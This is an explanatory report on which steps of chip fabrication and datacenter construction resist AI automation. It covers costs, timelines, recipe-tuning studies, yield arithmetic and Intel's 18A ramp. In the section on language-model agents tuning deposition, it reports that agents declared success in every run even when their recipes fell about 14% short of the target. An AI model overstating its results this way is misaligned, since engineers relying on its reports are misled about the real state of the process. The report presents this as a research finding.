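# Which steps in chip fabrication and datacenter construction resist automation by AI

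## How chips and datacenters are built, and why a step can resist automation

Semiconductor fabrication is the manufacture of chips on thin discs of silicon, in factories called fabs. A datacenter is a building, or a cluster of buildings, that houses servers and their power and cooling equipment. AI models run on chips from a handful of fabs, and many of those chips end up in datacenters that draw as much electricity as a city. AI systems can now do much of the desk work involved in making chips and building datacenters, including design, planning and data analysis. The rest of the work happens on factory floors, on building sites and in government offices, and it largely determines how quickly anyone can add more chips and datacenters.

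### From bare silicon to a packaged chip

A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern fabs, on which a fab builds many copies of a chip side by side, layer by layer. A process step is one operation on the wafer, such as laying down a thin film, printing a pattern, etching away unprotected material or cleaning off the residue. An advanced chip needs a thousand or more of these steps, and a wafer spends months passing through them. Each step runs on a production machine, called a tool, which follows a recipe that sets the temperature, pressure, gas flow, power and time. Yield is the share of chips on the wafer that work at the end. A speck of dust can ruin a chip. So can a slight drift in one recipe, and the damage sometimes shows up only hundreds of steps later.

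The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Lithography prints a pattern by projecting light onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so the machines work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. The Dutch company ASML makes all of these machines, which cost a few hundred million dollars each.

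To build a new fab, contractors first pour a heavy foundation that keeps vibration away from the tools, then build a cleanroom on it, a hall whose filtered air holds almost no dust. During tool installation, crews move in hundreds of tools, connect each one to power, vacuum, gases and chemicals, and run test wafers until it performs as it should. Process development is the search for recipes that work and for an order of steps in which they work together. For a new generation of chips, it starts on a research line years before the fab opens. After the tools are installed, the fab raises its output and yield to normal levels, a stage called the ramp, and then begins volume production. By this stage, automatic carriers move wafers between tools, and people mostly maintain the equipment.

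In the last step, packaging, a factory cuts the wafer into chips and mounts the working ones on a base that links them to other parts. In an AI chip, those parts include stacks of fast memory, which account for 63% of the cost of the chip's components, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of analyses by the research group Epoch AI.

The usual figures for timing come from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production, with "no shortcuts". Wei had some interest in saying so, since an analyst had just asked about Elon Musk's planned Terafab, a would-be rival. Still, TSMC's own schedule fits the estimate fairly well. Its second Arizona fab was built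 by April 2026, and Wei expected volume production there in the second half of 2027, so installing the tools and starting the ramp would take at least fourteen months after the building was ready.

TSMC plans to build faster at home. In October 2026 it announced another fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan for its "3-nanometer" chips (the number labels a generation, not the size of any part of the chip). Production should start in the first half of 2028, as Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, though site preparation may well have begun earlier.

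The usual cost estimate for a leading-edge fab is about $20 billion, most of it for tools. The news service Focus Taiwan puts TSMC's first three Arizona fabs at $65 billion, or just under $22 billion each. LaPedus, in the chip industry newsletter *Foundryecosystem Report*, called the usual estimate too low and suggested $55 billion or more, but the example was the Terafab, an unusually large project. For comparison, TSMC expects to spend close to $56 billion on all its capital projects in 2026.

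### From empty land to running servers

Building a datacenter takes fewer steps than making chips, but a larger share of them depends on outsiders. A developer looks for a site with enough land, a fibre link and some prospect of electricity, then applies for permits, which for American sites typically cover the building, air quality and water. Supplying power usually requires a grid connection, which involves studies, agreements and construction work before the site can draw from the public network, and a substation on the site to bring the voltage down. The building itself is a large, fairly simple shed. Electricians and pipefitters fill it with switchgear, backup batteries, cable, pumps and chillers, and set up rows of generators outside. Engineers then commission the site by testing the power and cooling systems, alone and together, before anyone relies on them. Servers go in near the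 end because they are the most expensive part and lose value quickly.

Epoch AI follows datacenter projects through satellite images and permit files. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, roughly the demand of a million American homes, for the large US sites it tracked. After the roof is finished, Epoch AI allows 150 days for interior work, server racks and networking before first operation, and pushes the date back if cooling or power equipment has not appeared by then. The 150 days are a default that Epoch AI chose as typical, not a measurement.

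Datacenters go up quickly by the standards of heavy construction, but schedules still slip. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt of total power by July 2026. A year later, it listed only two sites where the computing equipment alone exceeded that level: Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, at 1,037. With cooling and other overheads included, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts, probably also exceeds one gigawatt, but Meta's Prometheus, at 676, probably does not.

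In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt AI datacenter costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Its November 2025 estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The two estimates were made separately, so the lower figure does not show that building has become cheaper.

The cost of the hardware also explains why developers care so much about delays of a few weeks. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year when the up-front cost is spread over the life of the equipment, or $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. Nearly all of that is capital cost. At the lower figure, a site with its servers installed but no power to run them would lose roughly $600 million a month.

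### Four reasons a step can hold out

Even if an AI system could do anything a person can do at a desk, and do it much faster, parts of chip fabrication and datacenter construction would still move at their old pace.

Some steps resist automation because they need a skill that nobody has written down. After years of trials, an engineer who tunes an etch recipe may know which setting to change next but be unable to give a rule for it. An AI system can't learn this from manuals, because they don't contain it. Records of what skilled people did, in which circumstances, and how it turned out would help it learn.

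Other steps require manual work. When a part wears out inside an etch tool, a technician has to open the chamber, replace the part, close the chamber and run test wafers before production resumes. Software may identify the worn part in seconds, but the tool stays down until someone replaces it. Robots could take over this work if they became dexterous enough, and reliable enough for a fab to trust them around equipment where one wrong seal can ruin many wafers.

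Some steps also resist automation because they involve waiting. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, however well the pour is planned. A step's physical time floor is the shortest time it can take with a given method, and better planning cannot shorten the step beyond that. A new method can lower the floor or avoid it. For example, TSMC is adding 3-nanometer capacity without a new building by converting some of its 5-nanometer tools in Tainan.

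Finally, a step may resist automation because it needs someone's permission. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, estimates that a fab takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the gap to slow American permits and to construction that does not run around the clock. A change of law can shorten a statutory review, but more engineering talent cannot.

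Several of these reasons often apply at once, as in the Exyte figures. TechSpot, covering the same comparison, gave experience as the main reason for Taiwan's lead, since its contractors and suppliers have done this more often. If so, much of the gap is a matter of skill, and permit reform alone would close only part of it. The figures do not show how much of the 19 extra months comes from inexperience and how much from permitting. But the American duration is far above any physical minimum, since a comparable factory goes up elsewhere in half the time. The cause matters because each remedy works on only one kind of obstacle, so construction robots, for example, would not speed up permit approvals.

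### Tacit knowledge

The obstacle to automation that is hardest to see from outside is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. The term comes from Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) started from the cyclist, who keeps balance without being able to say how. He granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts involved, but argued that a learner who has practised each part separately must still discover how to combine them, which no instruction can teach. Similarly, he argued that a medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that this knowledge is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside. Fault-finding in a fab looks a lot like the medical example.

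Polanyi ran several things together under one word, and the sociologist Harry Collins pulled them apart. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguished three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down and have not. A company may be keeping it secret, or the expert may not realise that the other person needs to hear it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge lives in the body, like balance on a bicycle.
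- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person picks it up by taking part in the group's life. The rules of a language are of this kind, and so is the sense of how to ride that same bicycle through traffic.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins argued that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge, but that the collective kind resists this "as far as we can foresee". Collins gave the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but the community that eats the bread judges how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Collins also observed that all three kinds feel the same to a person who lacks them, because the way to get any of them is contact with someone who has it. Collins had seen this in the early 1970s while studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser.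 Much of what the builders had to learn from one another turned out to be relational, so it could have been written down. A fab team that cannot reproduce another team's result may likewise be unable to tell whether it lacks a trained eye or a single fact that nobody thought to mention.

This limits AI less than the philosophy might suggest, at least in one respect. Polanyi's argument concerned knowledge that people cannot put into words, but a system that learns from examples does not need anyone to tell it the rule. Language is the clearest case. Collins used it as one illustration of collective knowledge, though he allowed for surprises and disclaimed any prophecy, and language models have since become fluent by training on text, without anyone first writing out the rules. But people had already produced an enormous amount of text, whereas hardly anyone records what a technician's fingers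 feel when a fitting seats properly, or why an engineer distrusts a particular reading. Whether such records exist is probably a better guide to which skills AI will acquire than the type of knowledge involved.

### What a partial speed-up is worth

If AI accelerates some steps and leaves others alone, the gain for the whole project follows from a short piece of arithmetic known as Amdahl's law. It goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl's *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), and programmers use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Let p be the share of the original time that goes to the part being accelerated, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. The untouched part still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the accelerated part now takes p/s. So, as in the version that Saylor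 Academy teaches:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the steps that take up half of a project's time become ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if those steps took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. After the tenfold speedup, the other steps account for 91% of the remaining time, up from 50%, so most further speedup has to come from them.

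At the midpoints of Wei's ranges, a fab takes roughly four years, with two and a half for construction and one and a half for the ramp. If AI halved the ramp without shortening construction, the total would fall to three and a quarter years, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. If the ramp were instantaneous, the speed-up would be 1.6 times.

The formula assumes that the parts run one after another, but in real projects many of them overlap. The longest chain of dependent steps then determines how long the project takes, and speeding up a step outside that chain doesn't finish the project any sooner. For example, if a datacenter's grid connection is a year away, cutting the interior work from 150 days to 75 doesn't bring the opening forward.

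Amdahl's law also describes only how long one project takes, and companies can run several at once. TSMC, for instance, is building three new 3-nanometer fabs in parallel, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. Each takes as long as it would alone, but together they give TSMC three fabs' worth of chips, provided ASML can deliver enough lithography machines and contractors can find enough workers.

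## Developing the recipe for a process step

Finding a recipe takes both thinking, which AI can speed up, and experiments, which use wafers and tool time. How much AI shortens the search depends on how many experiments are still needed once the thinking is fast.

### Tuning a plasma etch

Nearly half of chipmaking steps use a plasma, an electrically charged gas, to remove or deposit material. To etch a hole, the tool fills its chamber with low-pressure gas and ionises it with radio-frequency power. Ions and reactive molecules eat into the wafer wherever a patterned mask leaves it bare. Gases that contain carbon also leave a Teflon-like coating that protects the mask and the sides of the hole. Too much coating stops the etch before it reaches the bottom, while too little lets the hole bulge and the mask wear away. Oxygen thins the coating, so the right flow of carbon-containing gas depends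 on the oxygen flow, as well as on power, pressure and temperature.

An engineer picks a recipe that ought to come close, runs it on a test wafer, cuts the wafer and photographs the cross-section with an electron microscope. The picture may show that the etched hole is too wide in the middle. The engineer guesses at a cause, changes a setting or two and runs another wafer. Deposition works much the same way, except that the engineer aims for a film of the right thickness and quality.

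In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) at Lam Research, which makes etch and deposition tools, put the cost of one such experiment at more than $1,000, counting the wafer, the tool time and the microscopy. At that price, engineers typically try about a hundred recipes, though eleven settings with twenty possible values each would give about 200 trillion combinations. Machine learning usually does well when data are easy to generate, as in chess, where a program can play itself millions of times, but here it has to work from a hundred data points or fewer.

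Simulation is cheaper, but a simulator needs real data too. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (Jia, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines a deep silicon etch that manufacturers use to run connections through stacked chips. The simulator's internal constants cannot be calculated from the tool's settings and can change between tools or recipes, so an engineer has to fit them to measured wafers. Nobody could observe the etch while it ran, so each wafer in the study gave only two measurements, the final depth of the hole and the angle of its walls.

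### Lam Research's etching game

Kanarik and colleagues used a game to test whether an algorithm could find a recipe more cheaply than an engineer. The game simulated an etch because real wafers would have cost too much, and differences between wafers and tools would have muddied the comparison. Players chose 11 settings to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide, and the simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 for every batch of recipes. A player won by bringing all six measurements within their limits at once, which a random recipe had a 0.003% chance of doing.

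Three senior engineers, with more than seven years of experience, and three juniors, with less than one, played the game. They submitted about four recipes at a time and changed only one or two settings in 95% of their choices. All improved quickly at first, then slowed because fixing one measurement upset another. The seniors spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress. The best senior reached the target after spending $105,000, equivalent to about 84 recipes at the average batch size.

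The computer players used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for expensive experiments. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far and estimates the model's uncertainty about untried settings. It then picks the next experiment by balancing settings that look good against settings with high uncertainty. Kanarik and colleagues ran three versions 100 times each and stopped any run that had cost as much as the best engineer's. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target before then. One run that they let continue past the limit finished at $739,000.

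The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching. Each run opened with 32 scattered random recipes, which would cost $33,000 even as a single batch, nearly a third of what the expert spent in total. An engineer would have known that many of those recipes were hopeless. Kanarik said in a Silicon Semiconductor interview, *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, that the algorithms "just got lost" early on because they had no map of the process. Their scored costs were also somewhat higher because they submitted one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each, while the engineers' batches of four cost $1,250 per recipe. But even at the engineers' rate, the $739,000 run would have cost more than four times what the expert spent.

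Kanarik and colleagues then had the expert start developing the recipe and hand over to an algorithm partway through. The algorithm received all the expert's results and a narrower range for each setting. The narrower ranges alone raised the chance that a random recipe would meet the target about ninetyfold, to 0.27%. The researchers tried five handover points, labelled A to E. At the earliest, fewer than half of the runs beat the expert. At point C, the best algorithm reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, including the expert's spending. With later handovers, the cost rose again.

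Cost forms a V when plotted against the point where the expert hands over to the algorithm. If the handover is early, the algorithm does better with each extra result because it still has too little data on how the settings affect the outcome. If it is late, the expert has started fine-tuning and is paying full price for experiments that give the algorithm little useful data. The expert changes one or two settings at a time, while the algorithm can change all 11 at once, which matters most when six measurements have to meet their targets together. Kanarik and colleagues found the bottom of the V only by trying all five handover points, so an engineer with a new process would have to guess where it lies.

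### What language models add to the opening

In 2023, Kanarik and colleagues expected human expertise to remain essential for the foreseeable future, though they suggested that building knowledge of the process into the algorithms could let them take over sooner. Language models have some of that knowledge from training on textbooks and papers. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026), a review from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a test in which a model had to choose the right gases for a film from those connected to a tool. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3.5 scored 0.39, GPT-4o 0.72 and o3 0.96. The models did worse on counterintuitive chemistry and on processes that are rare in the literature. That could matter in a leading fab, because companies keep their newest recipes secret.

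After choosing the gases, engineers still have to tune the process. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested whether agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 could tune atomic layer deposition, which builds a film from alternating pulses of two gases. Each gas reacts with the surface until no free sites remain, so beyond a certain length a longer pulse adds nothing. The engineer wants the shortest pulses that still fill every site. The agents worked on a simulated reactor, with five processes, two starting guesses and ten runs for each combination. They requested experiments, saw how much film had grown, and decided when to stop.

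The agents declared success in 199 of 200 runs. They usually needed 10 to 15 experiments, about as many as human researchers report in published work. An earlier statistical optimiser needed nearly ten times as many, though it also had to tune the pauses between pulses. Half of the agents' recipes gave film growth within 2% of the maximum, and three quarters came within about 5%.

The agents' reports of success were less reliable than those figures suggest. On a slow process with a poor starting guess, GPT-5 stopped, on average, at growth 14% below the maximum, and reported success every time. The pulse lengths also varied widely between runs of the same task. In another test, Yanguas-Gil added a fault that made the film keep growing as the pulse got longer, which a good process should not do. The agents caught it in only three to six runs out of ten, depending on its size. Their reasoning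 was generally sound, but when they missed the fault, they had mostly not tried pulses long enough to see it. A one-sentence hint about the gas or the expected growth cut the number of experiments from 21 to about 14 but did not improve the final recipe.

Lithography correction is a much larger problem than tuning two pulse lengths. Light spreads as it passes a mask, and neighbouring shapes distort one another, so engineers alter the shapes on the mask to print the intended pattern. The recipe for these corrections can run to tens of thousands of lines because engineers keep adding local rules for patterns that print badly, and each new rule can interfere with the old ones.

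Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VPEvolve*, gave this work to an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on four graphics processors. The agent could read process manuals, inspect the layout, edit the recipe and run Calibre, a commercial lithography program. After each trial, the model wrote down what it had learned, and it read those notes before the next one. They tested the agent on 20 patches of chip layout, ten from the layer that forms transistor gates and ten from the first layer of metal wiring, with ten trials per patch. They compared it with six other agent designs and with Bayesian optimisation. The main measure was the largest distance between where an edge should print and where it did. A run counted as a success if it cut that error by at least 0.1 nanometres without making other measures much worse.

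| Method | Worst error, gate layer (nm) | Worst error, metal layer (nm) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 | 22.1 | – |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 | 21.8 | 30% |
| ReAct, the best rival agent | 16.5 | 17.8 | 100% |
| VPEvolve without its notes | 8.1 | 16.1 | 95% |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 | 15.7 | 100% |

Bayesian optimisation did badly partly because it could only adjust settings that somebody had listed in advance, while the agents could write new rules for a trouble spot they had just found. The first trial made a large difference on the gate layer, where VPEvolve cut the median worst error to 8.4 nanometres. Nine more trials reduced it to 5.2. The notes helped, but most of the gain on that layer came without them.

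Li and colleagues scored their results in simulation, on layouts from an academic design kit for 45-nanometer chips, a generation that is nearly twenty years old. The limit of ten trials was a rule of the test, not a matter of cost, because each trial is a run of the Calibre software. With 100 trials on one metal-layer patch, an agent using another model brought the worst error down to 10.9 nanometers. Improving accuracy by running more trials would cost an etch engineer more.

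For etching, the closest thing to Lam's handover with a language model in the engineer's role is the calibration study by Jia and colleagues. The language model makes the early proposals, using what it knows of the process and the errors so far. Once enough simulations have accumulated, a conventional statistical model screens candidates instead. However, the proposals are for the simulator's internal constants, not the recipe. Nobody seems to have published a version of the Lam game in which a language model starts and a statistical algorithm finishes, let alone one on real wafers.

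### Results from real machines

Experiments on working equipment are fewer, and most of them use statistical algorithms. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) used Bayesian optimisation to run a sputtering machine at the Japanese company NTT. Sputtering knocks atoms off a block of material so that they settle on the wafer as a film, in this case of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. The algorithm chose the temperature, the power and the flows of argon and oxygen to lower the film's Urbach energy, an optical measure of disorder. After seven preliminary runs at different temperatures, it planned 59 more. The 56th run overall gave the best film, at 182 millielectronvolts, compared with a previous best of 280 for a sputtered film. A repeat with the same settings gave 184.

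People still loaded the wafers, up to five at a time, and carried each finished film to the optical instrument. Wakabayashi and colleagues analysed the data and found that the four settings acted almost independently, except that the best oxygen flow depended on the temperature. Researchers who tuned the settings one at a time, and then temperature and oxygen together, reached 163, a better result than the algorithm's. At NTT the algorithm went first and people finished, whereas in the Lam game the expert went first and the algorithm finished. The difference may be because an untrained algorithm has far fewer combinations to search with four settings than with 11.

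An algorithm can still handle eleven settings if people build enough knowledge into the search. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) worked with an industrial machine from ASMPT, a maker of packaging equipment, that cuts finished wafers into chips with several passes of a laser. Experts often need two to four weeks to find good settings for a new product. Leeftink and colleagues let experts decide how much each quality should count, gave the algorithm the machine's known limits, and kept its search close to the best results so far. The algorithm started with quick optical checks and only later used strength tests, which break the chips. On real product wafers, it matched the chip strength of the experts' process and cut 34% faster, with only a technician to run the machine. Some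 of its settings went against common engineering beliefs. An expert then adjusted the result to make it even faster.

Because this is production equipment, it is the strongest evidence here that software can take over weeks of expert tuning. But dicing comes at the end of the process, and an inspector can see most defects immediately. A bad etch early in the process may stay hidden until the wafer has been through many more tools.

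Language models have been tested less on real machines. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water to match three target colours. A language-model agent matched all three in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation. Each round took about five minutes and cost little more than the dye, so the result is weak evidence about experiments that cost $1,000 each.

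In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the harder task of writing recipes for a real sputtering machine. The product was an X-ray mirror made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The mirrors in EUV lithography machines work on the same principle. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at first and on Claude Fable 5.1 for every mirror that counted. It received the target and the deposition rates from the laboratory's past records. A mirror passed if its average pair thickness was within 3% of the target.

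The first two mirrors missed their target by about 20%. The agent had calculated correctly, but its records were out of date, and carbon was landing on the mirror 30% faster than recorded. The agent worked out new rates from X-ray measurements of those two mirrors and wrote a corrected recipe. The next mirror missed by 2.26%, and one more correction reduced the error to 0.79%. Using the model cost $42 in total.

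The agent still depended a great deal on the laboratory's staff and equipment. Before one run, the operator forgot to load a piece of glass, and the machine ran the whole recipe with an empty holder because the agent could read no sensor that would have shown the mistake. In an earlier attempt, the plasma never lit, and the agent did not notice because a power reading had stopped updating. Penkov and colleagues listed 16 such faults in the software, its settings and its interfaces. They also amended the agent's instructions seven times, three of them to add process knowledge missing from the records. The agent made its own mistakes too. It used the ruthenium rate for thin layers on a much thicker base layer, which came out at 13 nanometres instead of nearly 20, and it kept the setting after measurements had shown the shortfall.

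Four scored mirrors from one chamber are a small sample, and Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. Penkov and colleagues did set the pass mark before the first run, and people, not the agent, entered every measurement that counted toward the score. But the team skipped a planned comparison with a recipe written by a person in the same software, so the experiment can't show whether an engineer would have needed fewer corrections.

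### Why experiments will outlast the judgement

In the Lam game, the $105,000 paid for wafers, measurements and tool time, not the engineer's salary. Better judgement, from an engineer or an AI, would lower that cost only by reducing the number of experiments. Judgement now looks like a weaker obstacle to automation than the need to run experiments, at least for processes that the literature covers well. In the Argonne study, agents using 2025 models and given hardly any instructions needed about as many experiments as human researchers. It is still unclear whether this holds for the newest etches, where the knowledge is secret or tacit. A fab might find out by letting a model learn from the fab's own run records.

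Even a perfect guess needs a wafer to confirm it, and usually more than one, because identical recipes don't give identical results. In the mirror laboratory, three past runs with the same timing differed by 1.7% in thickness, so passing a test with a tolerance much tighter than 3% would have depended partly on luck. If single runs scatter by s, the average of n runs scatters by s divided by the square root of n. If single runs scatter by 2% and the engineer needs to know the true value to within 0.5%, that takes (2 / 0.5)² = 16 runs, whoever plans them. A good plan can spread the runs over several useful settings, but it still needs all 16. Most of the simulator tests don't account for these repeat runs, so they probably overstate how well the machines perform.

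Experiments also take time. At the agent's first settings, each mirror needed about 80 minutes of deposition for the 30 pairs alone, and then the X-ray measurement took place outside the laboratory. Companies can cut some of this time by using sensors inside the chamber instead of a separate instrument, running experiments side by side on several tools, and using simulators for more of the early screening. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, expect wafers to eventually serve mainly for checking and calibration. Kanarik and colleagues were more cautious. They argued that the settings interact near the target in ways that older data cannot predict, so each new process needs fresh measurements there.

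Engineers also have to be willing to run what the software proposes. Algorithms change many settings at once without giving reasons, and some of their proposals look like a waste of wafers. Kanarik and colleagues worried that engineers would intervene too early and raise the cost. Language models can explain their choices, and the rules that NTT drew from its data are simple enough for a person to check. Fabs still have good reason to be cautious, because a recipe that meets all its targets may spoil a step weeks later.

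## Raising yield in a new fab

During the ramp, engineers send thousands of wafers through the whole fab and look for whatever is making chips fail, including recipes that seemed fine when their step was checked alone. Much of that search is data analysis, which AI can speed up. But the data come from real wafers, and an advanced wafer takes roughly three months to get through a fab.

### One cycle of learning

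Wafers travel in lots of up to 25. After selected steps, an inspection tool scans a sample of them and flags spots that look different from the same place on neighbouring chips. According to *SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026), a wafer with too many flagged spots usually goes to an electron microscope, and an engineer then compares the pictures with a reference image, reads the tool's alarm log and the lot's history, and writes a report on the probable cause.

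At the end of the line, probes test every chip electrically. The results form a map of the wafer, and the pattern of failures often points to the cause. A ring of dead chips may come from an etch tool that treats the edge of the wafer differently from the centre, and a thin line may come from a scratch. If the map doesn't reveal the cause, a laboratory cuts into a dead chip to look for a defect such as a broken wire or blocked hole. Kaushik estimates that the whole analysis, from confirming the failure to reporting a cause, takes days to weeks of expert time.

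The engineers then make a change, such as adjusting an etch time or replacing a worn part, and run new wafers to see whether the yield improves. That completes one cycle of learning, which may take days if an inspection right after the faulty step can detect the fault. If the fault shows up only in the final electrical test, engineers have to wait for the wafer to finish, which takes most of three months when the faulty step comes early.

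### Faults that cross steps or need volume

Steps interact because each one works on what earlier steps left behind. Suppose a tool lays down a film that is slightly thicker than intended but within its limits. The next etch runs for its usual time and makes a hole that stops just short of the bottom of the film, so the metal that later fills the hole never touches the transistor. Both tools pass their checks, but the chip doesn't work. Engineers could thin the film or lengthen the etch, but a longer etch might damage something else.

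The textbook way to find the cause of a defect is to vary the process settings systematically and compare the results. Idé and Miyaguchi of IBM wrote in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (2025) that this is often impractical during a production ramp because there are too many settings to vary. A process with a thousand steps has 499,500 pairs of steps, and each step has several settings.

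Some faults show up only at high volume. A fault that affects one wafer in a thousand has about a 10% chance of appearing on a research line that runs 100 wafers, but it will appear about 15 times a month in a fab that runs 15,000 wafers a month. Volume production also needs several copies of each tool, and no two copies behave exactly alike. Tools also wear, so one that ran clean for its first few thousand wafers may start to shed particles.

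### What a yield percentage means

A yield figure means little without the size of the chip. heise online's *Intel's ex-chief Gelsinger comments on controversy over 18A yield* gives the extreme case of a wafer with a single defect. The yield would be zero if the whole wafer were one chip, but would round to 100% if the wafer held 400 chips.

The simplest yield formula assumes that chip-killing defects land at random, independently of one another. Let A be the area of the chip and D the defect density, and divide the chip into n tiny squares. Each square has a chance of A × D / n of containing a defect, and the chip works only if every square escapes, which has a probability of (1 − A × D / n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller, this approaches the Poisson formula:

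yield = exp(−A × D)

If 70% of the chips on a wafer work and each measures 1 cm², the defect density D is −ln(0.7), or about 0.36 defects per square centimetre. On the same process, an 8 cm² chip, about the size of the largest AI chips, would yield exp(−8 × 0.357), or about 6%. Roughly 65 such chips fit on a wafer, so about four would be free of defects. To raise the large chip's yield to 70%, engineers would have to cut the defect density to an eighth of its level.

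Real defects tend to cluster, which raises yield because several defects often hit the same chip, leaving others intact. Yield engineers account for this with refined formulas, commonly the negative binomial, yield = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 3 and the same 70% yield on the small chip, the 8 cm² chip yields 12%, twice the Poisson figure.

Chipmakers also sell partly faulty chips. An AI chip consists largely of identical cores, so the maker can switch off the broken ones, which makes the chip slightly slower. Suppose cores fill 80% of the 8 cm² chip and buyers accept a few missing ones. Then only the other 1.6 cm² has to be flawless, and under the Poisson formula the share of sellable chips rises from 6% to about 56%. A company could report either number as its yield, depending on whether it counts the partly faulty chips.

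### Intel's 18A process

Intel's 18A is the best public example of a difficult ramp. This 1.8-nanometer-class process introduced at once both a transistor whose gate surrounds the channel and power wiring on the back of the wafer.

The yield of Intel's 18A process was in dispute before volume production began. In late 2024, a South Korean newspaper reported that only about 10% of the chips worked, following tests by the chip designer Broadcom. Intel had already announced a defect density below 0.4 per square centimetre, which the analyst Ben Bajarin converted to a yield of about 60%, according to HotHardware's *Intel Downplays Reports Of 18A Chip Yield Woes Following Broadcom Chip Test*. The newspaper did not give the size of the chip, according to HotHardware's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger Sets The Record Straight*. Under the Poisson formula, 0.4 defects per square centimetre gives a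 60% yield on a chip of 1.3 cm² and 10% on one of 5.8 cm², so both figures could have been right.

At a conference in February 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said yields were "quite poor" when he took the job in March 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Intel Conference*, an automated summary of the talk. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026) reported that yields were also unpredictable and that Tan considered keeping 18A for Intel's own products. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the defect density that Intel had announced, which implies a 67% yield on a 1 cm² chip. Perhaps that density included only random defects and left out chips that were too slow or used too much power. Intel may also have measured it on unusually good wafers.

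Intel first tried to improve performance and yield together. It then settled performance and worked on yield month by month, as chief financial officer David Zinsner explained in TrendForce's *Intel Says 18A May Reach Strong Margins by 2027* (2026). Tan brought in PDF Solutions, which sells data-analysis software to fabs, and KLA, which makes inspection tools, and pushed for yield to rise 7 to 8% a month. Intel also started sharing more manufacturing data with its suppliers, which Zinsner said made a dramatic difference. If he is right, some of the missing knowledge was probably what Collins called relational, the kind that people could pass on but haven't.

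The ramp was still uneven a year after Tan arrived. In March 2026, Zinsner said that some wafers were yielding "a lot less" and others "a lot more". By July, Intel had reportedly solved that problem and was running up to 15,000 wafers a month (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*). That month, Zinsner said that 18A output was about 25% above target and that the main version of Panther Lake, Intel's new laptop processor, cost about half as much to make as in January (Intel, 2026, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*).

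The yield of Intel's 18A process reached 70% in November 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). Intel had also signed its first outside customer, for an improved version called 18A-P (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). The foundry business, which runs Intel's fabs, was still losing money, according to results from October (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*).

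It is not clear whether "7 to 8% a month" meant percentage points or relative growth. If it meant percentage points, nine months at 7.5 points would add 67 points between February and November 2026. Intel's yield would then have been about 3% in February, which is hardly believable because it was already selling Panther Lake. If each month's yield was 7.5% higher than the last, the February figure would have been about 37%. That is more plausible, though Intel may not have kept up the pace throughout.

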